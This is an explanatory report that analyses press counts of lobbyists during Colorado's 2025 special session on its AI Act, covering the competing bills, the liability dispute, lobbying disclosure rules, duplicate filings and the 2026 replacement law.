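# Press counts of lobbyists in Colorado's 2025 special session on its AI law

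## What was the special session deciding, and what must lobbyists disclose?

In August 2025, the Colorado legislature met for six days in a special session called by Governor Jared Polis. Among other business, it tried to rewrite the state's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. That failed, and lawmakers instead delayed the law by five months. Companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups all had lobbyists working on the bill. Colorado requires paid lobbyists to disclose which bills they work on and for whom, so reporters could count the entries. The most widely repeated count came from Axios Denver, which reported more than 100 companies and organizations and roughly 150 lobbyists.

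### The Colorado AI Act and its critics

The main duties in Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, concern "high-risk" systems. These systems make, or are a substantial factor in, consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Both the developer, which makes the system, and the deployer, the company or agency that uses it to decide about people, must take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias that arises from the system's use.

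The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* restated the law's more specific duties to change their dates. A developer must give deployers the documentation they need to assess the system, publish a summary statement, and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of learning of them. A deployer must run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and after any substantial modification. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make a decision about them, and give them more information if the decision goes against them. A company that complies is presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported.

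Polis had signed the act in 2024 and then led the effort to loosen it. His call for the special session, printed in full in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), gave financial reasons. Federal tax changes had opened a deficit that his budget office put at $783 million, and carrying out the AI Act would cost state agencies close to $5 million a year. Some of that would fall in the current fiscal year, because the act was to start on 1 February 2026. The state constitution limits a special session to the subjects the governor lists, and on AI Polis listed "adjustments and reductions to the fiscal and implementation impacts" of the act on businesses and governments.

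The technology industry complained more broadly that the act was too strict and would hold back innovation. The Colorado Sun also listed Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would enforce the act, among the critics who wanted it changed. Polis cited a joint letter in which he, Weiser and the act's sponsor had committed to making the law work. There was wide agreement that the act should change, but very little on how. A rewrite had already died in committee during that spring's regular session, and a last-minute attempt to postpone the start date had also failed.

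### Two bills

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat who wrote the act, did not want to reopen it in a special session, but he introduced a rewrite, Senate Bill 25B-004 (SB 4). Two other Democrats, Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, introduced House Bill 25B-1008 (HB 1008). Both bills would have dropped the risk projections required of developers and the appeals process required of deployers. The bills differed on what should replace those requirements, as The Sum & Substance reported in *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025).

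Under SB 4, a deployer that turned someone down for a job, insurance coverage or the like would have had 30 days to list the top 20 personal characteristics behind the decision. Consumer and worker groups backed the bill. Nina DiSalvo, policy director of the advocacy group Towards Justice, argued that AI decisions cannot be transparent without such explanations. Brittany Morris Saunders, head of the Colorado Technology Association, called the requirement "technically infeasible" and said it would be a particular burden on small firms.

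HB 1008 would have removed much more of the existing law. Its first version would have repealed the AI Act's standards outright, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025), the legislature's estimate of the bill's effects. AI systems would instead have had to comply with the state's general Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general could enforce against developers and deployers. Companies would have had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, and a deployer that turned someone down would have had to name the system and its developer. Business and technology groups and two officials of the Polis administration supported the bill, while the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, called it "a mirage of consumer protection."

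### Six days in August

Both bills cleared their first committees on Thursday 21 August. SB 4 passed 4-3 on party lines in the Senate, and HB 1008 passed 8-5 in the House. The roll call in the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) shows Lindstedt and two other Democrats joining the committee's five Republicans in voting for HB 1008. SB 4 was easier to advance because Rodriguez controlled the Senate calendar.

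On Friday, the second day of the session, the House Appropriations Committee reduced HB 1008, the bill that industry favored, to a postponement of the AI Act until 1 October 2026, according to a revised note by Colorado Legislative Council Staff. That left SB 4 as the only bill still under consideration that would change what the act required.

The bill's sponsors made concessions over the weekend. The committee had already exempted developers who release all the components of a system for free use and modification, along with certain anti-fraud tools at insured banks. Public agencies could wait for a public records request before explaining a decision. On Sunday 24 August the Senate rewrote the disclosure rule so that a person would have to ask for the information, and would then receive a description and list of the sources of the characteristics that had most influenced the result. That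 night leading Democrats told their colleagues they had the framework of a deal.

The same Sunday session had adopted the clause that sank it. Rodriguez's amendment on liability, which the Colorado Senate printed in its journal, starts from a case in which a deployer is already liable for a violation of law that its use of the system helped bring about. The developer then becomes jointly and severally liable with the deployer, provided that:

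- the deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose;
- the deployer used it in a way that the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate; and
- the deployer had not materially altered the output by supplying data that involved its own independent judgment.

Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of a score from a screening program, a court finds the rejection discriminatory and awards $100,000, and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the program's developer and the rest to the landlord. The tenant could still collect all $100,000 from the developer. The amendment would have let the developer seek the landlord's $70,000 share from the landlord, but the developer would recover little if the landlord could not pay.

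The three conditions made the clause narrower than its name suggests, because a developer would not have been liable under it if a customer used the tool in an unforeseeable way. *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, published by The Sum & Substance, reported that the amendment would also have removed a safe harbor, language in the original bill that shielded companies from liability. Technology leaders objected that no other American jurisdiction had such a liability clause and warned that AI development would leave the state. Rodriguez responded by asking whether a company whose system decides who gets hired, what tenants pay and who receives medical care should "ever be held to account." On the Senate floor, Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed nearly the opposite rule, under which a technology's creator would be liable only for intentionally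 engaging in discrimination, directing it or knowingly aiding it.

By Monday morning the deal was collapsing. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together and that "big tech" had refused the liability. But The Sum & Substance also described objections from public bodies, and Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the liability system would have raised legal risks for all businesses. The Colorado Sun reported that only "some in the tech industry" had ever joined the tentative agreement.

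That afternoon Rodriguez gave up on the rewrite and amended SB 4 so that it only moved the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, leaving the duties of developers and deployers unchanged. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the AI Act and SB 4 with him, took her name off the bill in protest. The delay was three months shorter than the one proposed in HB 1008, which lapsed in the House when the session ended.

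News outlets reported two different Senate tallies for SB 4, and both are probably right. The Sum & Substance gave 32-2 for Monday's vote, while The Colorado Sun (2025) gave 29-3 in its account of the last day. The House removed a leftover appropriation from the bill, so the Senate had to vote again on the House's version, and BillSponsor's *Colorado Senate Bill 4* (2025) lists a Senate roll call on a motion to concur. The House vote was 48-14. All three senators who voted no in the final tally were Democrats, as were all but two of the representatives who voted no. The Democratic opponents objected to the delay itself.

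The legislature adjourned on Tuesday 26 August, according to *Colorado Legislature Adjourns Special Session* (2025), a notice from State and Federal Communications for people who work under lobbying laws. Some accounts give the wrong date. Polis signed SB 4 on 28 August, and the argument over the substance of the AI act continued into 2026, when the legislature replaced the act.

### Who must register, and what they must file

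Colorado law defines lobbying broadly. It includes any communication with a covered official, such as a legislator or the governor, to influence a bill at any stage from drafting to veto, as well as asking someone else to make the contact. It also includes trying to influence whether the governor calls a special session or what goes into the call.

Anyone paid to lobby is a professional lobbyist and must register with the Colorado Secretary of State before starting. The office's *Lobbying Guidance Manual* (2020) applies this rule even to a nonprofit employee who spends only 30% of the job on lobbying. An in-house lobbyist's client is the employer. A union's policy officer who lobbies and a contract lobbyist with many corporate clients are therefore both registered as professional lobbyists.

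Several kinds of people who try to influence legislators do not have to register as professional lobbyists. Clients do not register or file anything; their lobbyists report the information about them. Volunteers are exempt, as are people who only testify before a committee as experts. State employees do not register as professional lobbyists, but each principal department must designate a liaison who reports its lobbying. The two administration officials who spoke for HB 1008 would therefore not have had to register as professional lobbyists to do so.

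The Colorado General Assembly's *Lobbyist Transparency Act* (2019) made same-week counts of lobbyists possible. It requires lobbyists to enter the bill number and their client's position in the state's electronic filing system within 72 hours of agreeing to work on new legislation for a client or taking a new position on a bill. The current text, in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Disclosure statements*, applies this deadline to both regular and special sessions. Lobbyists must also disclose new clients within 24 hours while the legislature is sitting.

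The 72-hour reporting deadline was half the length of the special session, though it is short compared with a regular session of 120 days. A lobbyist who took on SB 4 for an existing client on Sunday evening, as the liability amendment was going through, had until Wednesday evening to report it, and the legislature had adjourned by then. Any count a reporter made during the session could therefore miss lobbyists who had followed the rules.

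The position must be one of four, which the Colorado Secretary of State defines as follows:

| Position | What it means |
|---|---|
| Supporting | The client wants the bill to pass |
| Opposing | The client wants the whole bill defeated |
| Amending | The client wants changes to the bill |
| Monitoring | The client has no stated position and has not told the lobbyist to argue for one |

These positions apply to a bill as a whole, and the system has no field for a view on a particular amendment. A client that accepted SB 4's disclosure rules but opposed its liability clause would most naturally be listed as "amending," and so would a client that wanted a stronger liability clause. SB 4 also kept the same number while its contents changed. It was a transparency bill on Thursday, a liability bill by Sunday night and a bill to postpone the AI law on Monday. Only the dates on an entry can indicate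 which version a lobbyist had in mind.

Each entry lists the lobbyist, the client, the bill and the position, along with a start date and an end date. In an early copy of the filings on SB 4, at FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), the Colorado Mortgage Lenders Association appears on three lines, one for the firm Recht Kornfeld and two for individual lobbyists. All three list the position as amending from 21 August, with the end date still open. The association appears more than once because the rules require a lobbying firm and the lobbyists it employs to file separately. Counting lines therefore overstates the number of people or clients.

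Anyone can look up the filings on the Secretary of State's website, which logs each change of position, and commercial bill trackers copy them. Lobbyists report their income later and in less detail, in monthly statements due on the 15th of the following month, so figures for the August 2025 special session were not due until mid-September. The statements give the total each client paid for the month's lobbying, without dividing it by bill. A client that hired one lobbyist for the budget, health insurance and AI that month appears with a single figure for all three.

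## How many lobbyists were counted, and who hired them?

Axios' Denver edition analyzed state records and found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists "to shape Rodriguez's bill," SB 4. The count therefore leaves out anyone who worked only on HB 1008 or on either of two Republican bills about the AI Act. Axios published the finding in *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025) on Tuesday 26 August, the day the legislature adjourned. Simon quotes it in *Colorado's AI Act*, an article for business lawyers.

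Axios named Amazon, major health care companies and a coalition of technology executives as clients with more than one lobbyist. *The big winner of the special session?* (Bzdek, 2025) identifies the coalition as TechNet. Vince Bzdek, an editor at Colorado Politics, took the number of lobbyists in his column from Axios. The Colorado Sun reported that lobbyists were "livid" and that shouting filled the halls, but it did not count the lobbyists, so neither outlet independently confirms the Axios figure.

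### What counts as one lobbyist

The filings on SB 4 allow a partial check of the press counts. FastDemocracy has an early copy that records no legislative action after the bill's introduction on 21 August, although one entry has a start date of 25 August. The copy is much too short to be the list that Axios used, but it is long enough to show how much the total depends on what one counts.

| What one counts in the early SB 4 filings | Total |
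|---|---|
| Lines | 47 |
| Different names in the lobbyist column | 30 |
| Individual people among those names | 22 |
| Different client names, as typed | 27 |
| Clients, after merging variant names | 24 |

Comcast accounts for three of the 47 lines. Scott Chase and the firm Politicalworks each have one for "Comcast Cable Company," and Elizabeth Peetz has one for "Comcast," so a tally of distinct names would count the company twice. Amazon and United Airlines also appear under two names each. The total of 24 clients reflects a judgment to count the Colorado Organization for Latina Opportunity and Reproductive Rights (COLOR) and the COLOR Action Fund separately.

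Chase and Politicalworks are also both listed for Microsoft, eBay and the Payments Coalition, so together they account for eight lines. Counting only individuals would remove this kind of duplication, but it would wrongly show the American Innovators Network with no lobbyist, because that client's only entry is a firm, August Policy Strategies.

The lists for other 2025 bills have the same problem. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* list for House Bill 25-1212 again has three lines for Comcast under two client names, one each for Travis Berry, Chase and Politicalworks. Its list for House Bill 25-1090 has two lines for the advocacy group 9to5 Colorado, one for Salazar & Associates and one for Leigh Salazar. These five lines contain five lobbyist names and three client names, but only two clients. If Politicalworks is Chase's own firm and Salazar & Associates is Salazar's,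 three people did the lobbying. That would be ordinary, since the Colorado Secretary of State treats even a self-employed lobbyist as a lobbying firm.

The duplication was far greater on HB 1008. A later copy of the filings on that bill, FastDemocracy's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, lists two firms and six individuals who all worked for the same six clients, with a separate line for each pairing of lobbyist and client, 48 in all. The clients included the health services company Acentra, the dental insurer DentaQuest and the National Association of Theatre Owners. The filers spelled the theatre owners' name four ways and the name of Notarize, an online notary company, three ways, including "Notorize."

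*CHORUS*, a dataset of interest groups' positions on state legislation, required a procedure to merge the different names used for the same group. It reports that groups misspell their own names, vary the abbreviations and sometimes register under a parent organization, and that merging the names with complete accuracy is extremely difficult. Colorado's official list of clients, the Secretary of State's *Client Lobbyist Directory* (2025), also has this problem. It lists the school district 27J Schools twice, once under that name with the firm The Policy Matters and three of its lobbyists, and once as "27J Schools - Policy Matters" with another lobbyist.

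Simon and Bzdek repeat Axios's result without saying whether Axios removed duplicates. Colorado reporters have known about the problem of duplicates for years. When The Colorado Sun (2020) analyzed lobbying income, it excluded payments from firms to their own employees and subcontractors "when possible."

Axios's totals are not enough to determine how it counted lobbyists. They work out to about 1.5 lobbyists per client, which falls between the 1.25 lobbyist names per client and roughly two lines per client in the early SB 4 filings. If Axios counted distinct names and included firms, the number of people was probably well below 150. Removing the firms from the early filings cuts 30 names to 22, and the same proportion would reduce 150 to about 110. This estimate is rough because the clients who filed first may have used firms more or less often than those who filed later.

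The number of clients also depends on when the filings are counted. The Center for Responsible Lending's entry on HB 1008 starts on 1 September, six days after the legislature adjourned, so an autumn count would include a client that no reporter could have found on 26 August.

The word "hired" can also be misleading because some registered lobbyists already worked for the client. For example, Loren Furman, one of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's two lobbyists in the early SB 4 filings, is its president.

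### Who the clients were

Ten of the 24 clients in the early SB 4 filings were technology or telecommunications companies or their associations. A stricter count might leave out HopSkipDrive, which arranges rides for schoolchildren, and Transfr, which makes job-training software. The table below sorts all 24 by sector and adds some of the other clients that filed on HB 1008. The added clients show how wide the interest in the AI Act was, but they may not have been part of Axios's count, which covered only SB 4.

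| Sector | Clients and positions on SB 4, early filings | Some other clients and positions on HB 1008 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and telecommunications | Amending: American Innovators Network, Colorado Technology Association, Comcast, eBay, Microsoft, TechNet. Monitoring: Amazon, AT&T, HopSkipDrive, Transfr | Supporting: Ibotta, Information Technology Industry Council. Amending: A16Z Capital Management, Axon. Monitoring: Intuit, TikTok |
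| Other business | Amending: Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Colorado Mortgage Lenders Association, Corebridge Financial, Payments Coalition, United Airlines | Supporting: Boulder Chamber. Amending: Colorado Association of Realtors, Frontier Airlines, Southwest Airlines. Monitoring: Fidelity, Lockheed Martin, Mastercard |
| Health care | Amending: Colorado Behavioral Healthcare Council, Colorado BioScience Association. Monitoring: America's Health Insurance Plans | Supporting: Banner Health, CVS Health. Amending: Cigna, Colorado Hospital Association. Monitoring: AdventHealth, UnitedHealth |
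| Public bodies and their associations | Amending: Colorado Municipal League. Monitoring: Colorado Counties, Inc. | Supporting: St. Vrain Valley School District. Amending: Denver Public Schools, Jefferson County. Monitoring: City and County of Denver |
| Labor and advocacy groups | Supporting: ACLU of Colorado, Colorado AFL-CIO, COLOR, COLOR Action Fund | Opposing: AARP, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, Teamsters Local 455. Amending: Center for Democracy & Technology |

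No client in the early filings opposed SB 4. The technology companies and business groups that took a position all asked for changes, and the four labor and advocacy clients supported the bill. Most of these entries date from 21 August, three days before the Senate adopted the liability clause that industry rejected, so they do not reflect clients' reactions to it.

Clients often took different positions on the two bills. The ACLU, the AFL-CIO and both COLOR groups supported SB 4 and opposed HB 1008. The Colorado Municipal League wanted to amend SB 4 but supported HB 1008. America's Health Insurance Plans, the national insurers' association, monitored SB 4 and sought to amend HB 1008, while the Colorado Behavioral Healthcare Council sought to amend SB 4 and monitored HB 1008.

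A client could have two positions on the same bill at once. Lobbyists for Colorado Concern, a business group, filed as "amending" HB 1008 on 22 August. On 25 August, two of the group's lobbyists filed as opposing it, while another's "amending" entry remained open. Anyone sorting clients into supporters and opponents would have to decide how to classify the group.

Many of the non-technology clients were interested in the AI Act because they used AI systems. The Colorado Association of REALTORS told members in its *2025 Special Legislative Session Update* (2025) that its "sole focus" was the tools agents use to check who they are meeting at a showing. The association objected that the Act's broad definition of an AI system covered some identity-verification and fraud-prevention tools, such as the app FOREWARN. An agent who used one could then face disclosure duties, and penalties for getting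 them wrong. Two lobbying firms filed for the association on HB 1008, and both listed their position as "amending."

Cities, counties and school districts also stood to become deployers, and local governments in Colorado routinely pay for lobbying. The Colorado Sun (2023) found that two of the state's 15 biggest lobbying clients were local governments: Denver, which had paid just over $200,000, and Boulder County, which had paid $193,000.

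More groups appear in committee testimony, though testifying does not prove that a group had a lobbyist. Vinhcent Le of TechEquity Action and Alejandra Beatty of the Boulder Area Labor Council supported SB 4 at the Senate hearing on 21 August, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record. Neither organization appears in the early filings. Speakers for TechNet, the Colorado Chamber and CASE, the school executives' association, asked for amendments. Several other witnesses who supported the bill represented only themselves.

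Testimony at the same hearing shows gaps in the early filings. Andrew Wood testified for TechNet and Rachel Beck for the Chamber. Both have entries on HB 1008 that start on the day of the hearing, but neither appears in the early copy for SB 4.

### Monitoring, effort and money

Six of the 24 clients in the early SB 4 filings, accounting for ten of the 47 lines, listed their position as monitoring, meaning they had taken no side. Axios probably counted this work, though its phrase "to shape Rodriguez's bill" does not describe monitoring well. Axios named Amazon, and both of Amazon's entries in those filings, for Cammie Grant and the firm Clear Strategies, are for monitoring. Amazon could have changed its position on SB 4 later in the week, but on HB 1008 the same two lobbyists stayed at monitoring throughout the session. TechNet, by contrast, had a firm and three individuals on SB 4, all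 seeking amendments.

A client that monitors a bill may still care a great deal about its subject. The Sun's 2023 analysis found that the tobacco company Altria had eight lobbyists monitoring a single measure on nicotine taxes. During the special session, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston joined the mayors of Colorado Springs and Aurora in urging legislators to stop the AI Act from taking effect in February, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025). The mayors feared that the act would drive away companies and jobs and cost millions of dollars to carry out. Yet Denver's four entries on HB 1008, one for a firm and three for individuals, all recorded monitoring, and they stayed that way even after a House committee turned HB 1008 into a bill to postpone the act.

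The mayors' letter was about the AI Act and the filings were about one bill, so they don't contradict each other. But this difference makes the recorded positions a poor guide to what clients wanted. It would be wrong to count Denver as an opponent of HB 1008 or to treat the city as indifferent to the AI Act.

An entry also does not show how much work a lobbyist did. All 48 lines that the two firms and six individuals filed for their six clients on HB 1008 were for monitoring. One person could have read the bill once and reported to all six clients. A lobbyist who spent the whole weekend negotiating the text of SB 4 for a single client would appear on one line. The monthly payment figures do not show the work done on each bill either, because they cover all of a client's bills together.

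### How large was the count?

Colorado has 100 legislators, so 150 lobbyists on one bill is three for every two lawmakers. Lobbyists also outnumber legislators in the state overall. In 2019 The Colorado Sun found five lobbyists for every lawmaker, or about 500. If the total was similar in 2025 and the count of 150 included few duplicates, roughly three in ten of the state's lobbyists worked on SB 4.

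Other bills offer a better comparison. Axios Denver's *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* (April 2026) reported that more than 200 companies and organizations had hired lobbyists to track House Bill 26-1054, on worker safety. Nine other bills had each attracted more than 100 "organizations and lobbyists." That wording may mean that Axios added the two groups together, in which case some of the nine had fewer than 100 clients. SB 4, with more than 100 clients, would probably have ranked among the ten or so most lobbied bills of the 2026 session, with perhaps half as many clients as HB 26-1054.

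Long lists of filings were also common before the special session. In Colorado Capitol Watch's alphabetical list for one bill from the spring of 2025, the Colorado Technology Association appears more than 80 lines down.

The 2026 bills were part of a regular session, in which clients have months to notice a bill and assign someone to it. SB 4 drew its 100 clients in less than a week, which is fast, although many of them had been following attempts to change the AI Act since the spring and already had lobbyists under contract. Lobbyists in a regular session also divide their attention among hundreds of bills, but in the August 2025 special session a client interested in AI had only four to choose from, and two of those died early.

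## How were the counts used, and do they explain the outcome?

Axios counted every client's lobbyists on SB 4, regardless of the client's position on the bill. Two writers who repeated the number attributed it to one side and drew opposite conclusions from it.

### From every client to one industry

In a column of 30 August 2025, four days after the Axios story, Bzdek wrote that "the tech industry hired 150 lobbyists" to put pressure on the AI bill, citing Axios. He left out that Axios had attributed the hiring to more than 100 companies and organizations, but kept its examples of clients with several lobbyists. As a result, health care companies appear two paragraphs later to be part of the tech industry. Bzdek later wrote in the same column that Rodriguez "faced pushback from all those lobbyists."

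The early SB 4 filings at FastDemocracy do not support either statement. Even on a broad definition, technology and telecommunications clients employed only 16 of the 30 lobbyists named. Another five worked for the ACLU, the AFL-CIO and the two COLOR groups, all of which supported Rodriguez's bill. If the full list had the same mix, about 80 of Axios's 150 lobbyists would have worked for technology clients and about 25 for the bill's supporters. These estimates are rough because the early filings are incomplete, and some of the 80 would only have been monitoring the bill.

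Bzdek also compared the 150 lobbyists with Colorado's 100 legislators and presented the difference of 50 as a sign of the tech industry's clout. But lobbyists always outnumber legislators in Colorado. The Colorado Sun's lobbyist total for 2019 exceeded the number of legislators by almost 400.

In the article for business lawyers, Simon quotes Axios's sentence accurately, but the count changes elsewhere in the piece. In the summary at the top, "over 150 lobbyists" clash over four bills, whereas Axios counted "roughly 150" and included only those working on SB 4. Near the end, Simon writes that the industry "mobilized more than 150 lobbyists, four different repeal/replacement bills" and months of negotiations. This attributes all the lobbyists and all four bills to industry, although unions and consumer groups backed one of the bills, SB 4.

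### Did the industry win?

Bzdek called the tech industry the special session's biggest winner. Simon called the result "no victory for Big Tech," because so many lobbyists had obtained only a short delay and the Colorado AI Act remained law.

Simon was right about the text of the law. SB 4, as Polis signed it, left every duty in the act in place and gave the industry no exemptions or safe harbors. By refusing the rewrite, companies kept a law that was stricter in some respects than the rewrite. On a law firm's podcast, Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), Rodriguez described SB 4 as an attempt to cut the act down to disclosures and a right to correct errors, without its risk assessments or duty of care.

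But Simon understated the delay, which was nearly five months (1 February to 30 June), not four. Simon also discounted it because the act's defenders had already proposed a delay of about three months. But that offer was itself a concession to the industry. The defenders made it only on Sunday 24 August, and *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks* (2025), a Colorado Sun story that the radio station KUNC republished, reports that until then Rodriguez had been "wholly opposed" to moving the date.

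By then HB 1008, the bill that industry favored, proposed only an eight-month delay. The Colorado Sun reported that Polis and tech leaders in particular had hoped to postpone the argument until 2026. The industry got five of the eight months and avoided the liability clause. Bzdek's verdict therefore fits what the industry wanted that week better than Simon's does, even though Bzdek misreported the number behind it.

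Others reached Bzdek's conclusion without a count. Oduro's *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025) blamed industry pressure over the weekend, especially complaints about the responsibility that SB 4 would put on developers. Oduro, policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, had testified for the bill and so was not a neutral observer.

### What legislators and industry said

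Alamosa Citizen reported that Rodriguez told the Senate the tech industry had decided "overnight" that it would rather return to the 2024 law than accept the compromise. Titone said the big companies had refused to compromise or accept any liability, and wanted unreasonable influence over the drafting. StateScoop's *The cost of delaying Colorado’s AI Act* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with Titone, names Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce among the companies that applied pressure. Of the three, only Microsoft appears in the early SB 4 filings, though the others could have filed later or worked through a trade association.

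Senator Julie Gonzales, a Denver Democrat, said all 35 senators had witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage," but she voted for the delay. Representative Sheila Lieder, a Littleton Democrat, asked whether people are "really free" when private entities have so much power over who gets jobs, health care and loans. The Colorado Sun quoted her among Democrats who complained that the tech lobby was bullying the legislature, but her quoted words are about companies' power over the public.

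None of the four cited a number of lobbyists in these remarks, and Rodriguez and Gonzales spoke on Monday, before Axios published its count. Their complaints are therefore separate evidence of intense pressure, although Rodriguez and Titone were also explaining the failure of their own bill. Senator Judy Amabile, a Boulder Democrat, described pressure from more than one direction, saying in the story KUNC republished that "every single little fiefdom of stakeholder groups" was fighting with the others.

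Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber and other industry leaders denied breaking a deal, saying they had never agreed to one, according to the Daily Camera's *Colorado lawmakers hit a familiar wall*. Furman also objected to lawmakers' anti-tech comments and argued that Colorado could not close itself off to a large and growing sector.

Reporting from Sunday night supports Furman on this point. Rodriguez said then, "There's no deal yet," though he later said the negotiations had "reached a deal" by that night. Representatives of the largest tech companies told reporters they had been left out of the talks. If the largest developers never agreed, their lobbyists did not break a promise, but they did help stop an agreement that other groups had made.

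Other opponents of the rewrite said more time would help. Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association said the delay would let everyone work together on "practical solutions." Representative Michael Carter, a sponsor of HB 1008, said, "Let's do it right. Let's not rush it."

### Other explanations for the delay

The number of people on each side is a poor guide to which side will win. At the Senate hearing on 21 August, 26 of the 45 witnesses supported SB 4, 14 asked for amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). Despite this majority, the bill's supporters did not get the rewrite they wanted.

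A larger count from 2026 also did not indicate a winner. Westword's *Both Colorado Data Center Bills Rejected in Final Days* (2026) reported that 196 individual lobbyists had taken positions for 150 clients on one or both of two competing data center bills. Business groups backed one bill and consumer and environmental advocates backed the other, but both bills died in committee.

The short special session was one of several other pressures that help to explain the August delay. Before it began, Rodriguez doubted that legislators could pass an AI bill in the three days the session was expected to last, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chamber of commerce leader told Colorado Politics (2025) that the work should have taken much longer and involved more people.

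But more time had not helped before. A task force had worked on the act for about a year, and legislators had ended the 120-day regular session in May without changing it. In TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*, Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, said that labor groups had given business 90% of what it wanted that spring and that this still was not enough.

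The liability dispute is the best-supported immediate cause. The Colorado Sun reported that the August compromise collapsed mainly over this issue, and Rodriguez and Titone gave the same reason. Lobbying and liability are compatible explanations, because lobbyists pressed the liability objection. But a few large developers with a handful of lobbyists might have been able to stop the deal, so its collapse does not show that 150 lobbyists were needed.

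The clients in Axios's count were also divided over liability. SB 4 would have shifted some of it from deployers, including schools and local governments, to developers. The Colorado Municipal League and Microsoft therefore had conflicting interests on liability, although both filed as "amending."

Democrats controlled both chambers and could have passed SB 4 without Republican votes, but they were split. On Saturday 23 August, Rodriguez removed Senator Jeff Bridges, a possible "no" vote, from the Senate Appropriations Committee and added two Democrats who supported the bill. That changed the committee's Democratic majority from 4-3 to 5-2, The Colorado Sun reported. The committee then passed SB 4 by 4-3 on Sunday, and Amabile was the only Democrat to vote no. On the old committee, Amabile and the three Republicans could have defeated it.

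The governor wanted a delay too. Two officials in the Polis administration had called SB 4's disclosure requirements infeasible, and The Sum & Substance warned that Polis might not sign the bill. Attorney General Phil Weiser had called the act "problematic," according to the law firm Clark Hill. The mayors of Colorado's three largest cities were willing to accept a delay if a rewrite took too long, Colorado Politics reported. A count of professional lobbyists would leave out most of this pressure, because officials who speak for themselves do not need to register.

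### A new law in 2026

After the special session, Polis convened a working group at the Colorado Chamber's recommendation. Business, technology and consumer groups took part, and some meetings were private. Rodriguez said on the podcast in January 2026 that the group was meeting weekly with a facilitator. His account of the delay was milder than it had been in August. He said some companies had not been ready for the February start, and acknowledged that earlier talks had not involved small startups enough.

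The group released a draft in March. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the draft became Senate Bill 26-189 with one significant change, a tighter limit on companies' chance to fix violations before facing penalties. Sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, and it had passed both chambers by 9 May. Only eight lawmakers, all Republicans, voted against it at any stage, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

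Passing the 2026 bill took only a few days longer than the whole 2025 special session. The groups had an agreement in 2026, and they asked legislators not to change it. Lack of time had therefore mattered in August 2025 mainly because the groups arrived without an agreement.

The new law replaced the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). It requires companies and public agencies to tell people when AI plays a role in a consequential decision. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision can ask what personal data the system used, correct mistakes and request a human review. The new law drops the earlier act's duties to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess risks.

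Simon had predicted that wholesale changes would be "practically impossible" with only months left before the act was due to take effect, but the legislature replaced it less than seven weeks before that date.

The replacement law starts on 1 January 2027. Draft rules issued in October 2026 kept that date. But in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

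The outcome made the 2025 delay look more valuable to business than it had at the time. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* listed the rewrite among business's major wins. But new pressures had appeared since August. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the act, the U.S. Justice Department had joined the suit, and Weiser had agreed in April to suspend enforcement. Consumer groups had also accepted the new bill. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the working group, told legislators that all sides had made concessions.

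### "Massive amounts of money"

Rodriguez sponsored the replacement bill, and Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) quoted him calling it "an appropriate balance." But at a committee hearing on 5 May, he said the bill was less comprehensive than the 2024 law and blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence AI policy.

Neither Woodruff nor the Miami Herald's report supports these remarks with a dollar figure. The best-known total for lobbying in Colorado is much broader. According to Axios' *Capitol Pulse*, lobbyists received a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year, more than twice the amount a decade earlier. Bzdek cited this record as background to the tech industry's growing influence.

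The $69.6 million covers all clients and all subjects, including air quality, housing and an earlier special session on property taxes. The state's bankers and hospital associations registered more positions on bills than any other clients. The fiscal year ended in June 2024, about a month after Polis signed the AI Act. The total could therefore include some money for lobbying on the original act, but none for work on SB 4 more than a year later.

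Axios's 2025 count cannot supply the missing figure, because it covers people and not payments.
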